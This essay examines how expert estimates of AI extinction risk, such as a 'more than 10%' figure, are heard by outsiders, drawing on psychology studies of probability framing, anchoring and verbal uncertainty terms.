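Axios points out that inside an AI laboratory, a figure like Evan Hubinger's "more than 10%" can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while outsiders hear it as they would a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft would end in catastrophe. The outsiders' reaction is reasonable. An estimate based on judgement can easily be wrong, but it is as likely to be too low as too high unless there is reason to suspect bias.

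People who give the same estimate can also hold very different beliefs. One person may be fairly sure that the risk is close to 10%. Another may be evenly split between a theory that puts it at 19.8% and one that puts it at 0.2%, which averages to 10%. A good experiment could change the second person's estimate a lot and the first person's hardly at all.

Professionals also react to how a probability is expressed. Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000) asked forensic psychologists and psychiatrists whether to discharge a patient who might become violent. When the risk was described as a 20% chance, 21% of the clinicians refused to discharge him. When they read that 20 out of every 100 similar patients would commit violence, 41% refused, probably because the second version made the violent patients easier to picture. There are no similar cases of human extinction to count, so "one in ten" may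 create a more vivid image than "10%" without adding evidence.

If an outcome is frightening enough, people may hardly notice its probability. Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001) asked students how much they would pay to avoid an electric shock. The typical answer was $7 for a 1% chance and $10 for a 99% chance. To avoid losing $20, students would pay $1 at 1% and $18 at 99%. If people react to extinction as the students did to the shock, a warning of a 1% chance could frighten them almost as much as a warning of a 10% chance, although the difference matters greatly to anyone deciding how much to spend on prevention.

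People's own estimates are just as unstable. Karger described a survey in which American college graduates typically gave a 2% chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100. Others first saw the odds of some very rare events, and they typically answered about one in 30 million. The examples reduced the estimate by a factor of 600,000, which suggests that many people had no particular number in mind before someone asked.

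Replacing numbers with words can mislead readers. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) found that readers interpreted phrases in climate reports, such as "very likely", as much less extreme than their official definitions, even when they could look those definitions up. Giving a numerical range may work better. Van der Bles and colleagues (2020) found that a range around a statistic reduced trust only slightly, while a vague verbal warning of uncertainty reduced it more. They tested facts such as unemployment figures, so the result may not apply to estimates of extinction risk.

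An expert who gives a range can also explain what evidence would move the estimate up or down. That explanation would help a politician more than a number alone, but Schumer's thirty-second limit left no time for it.
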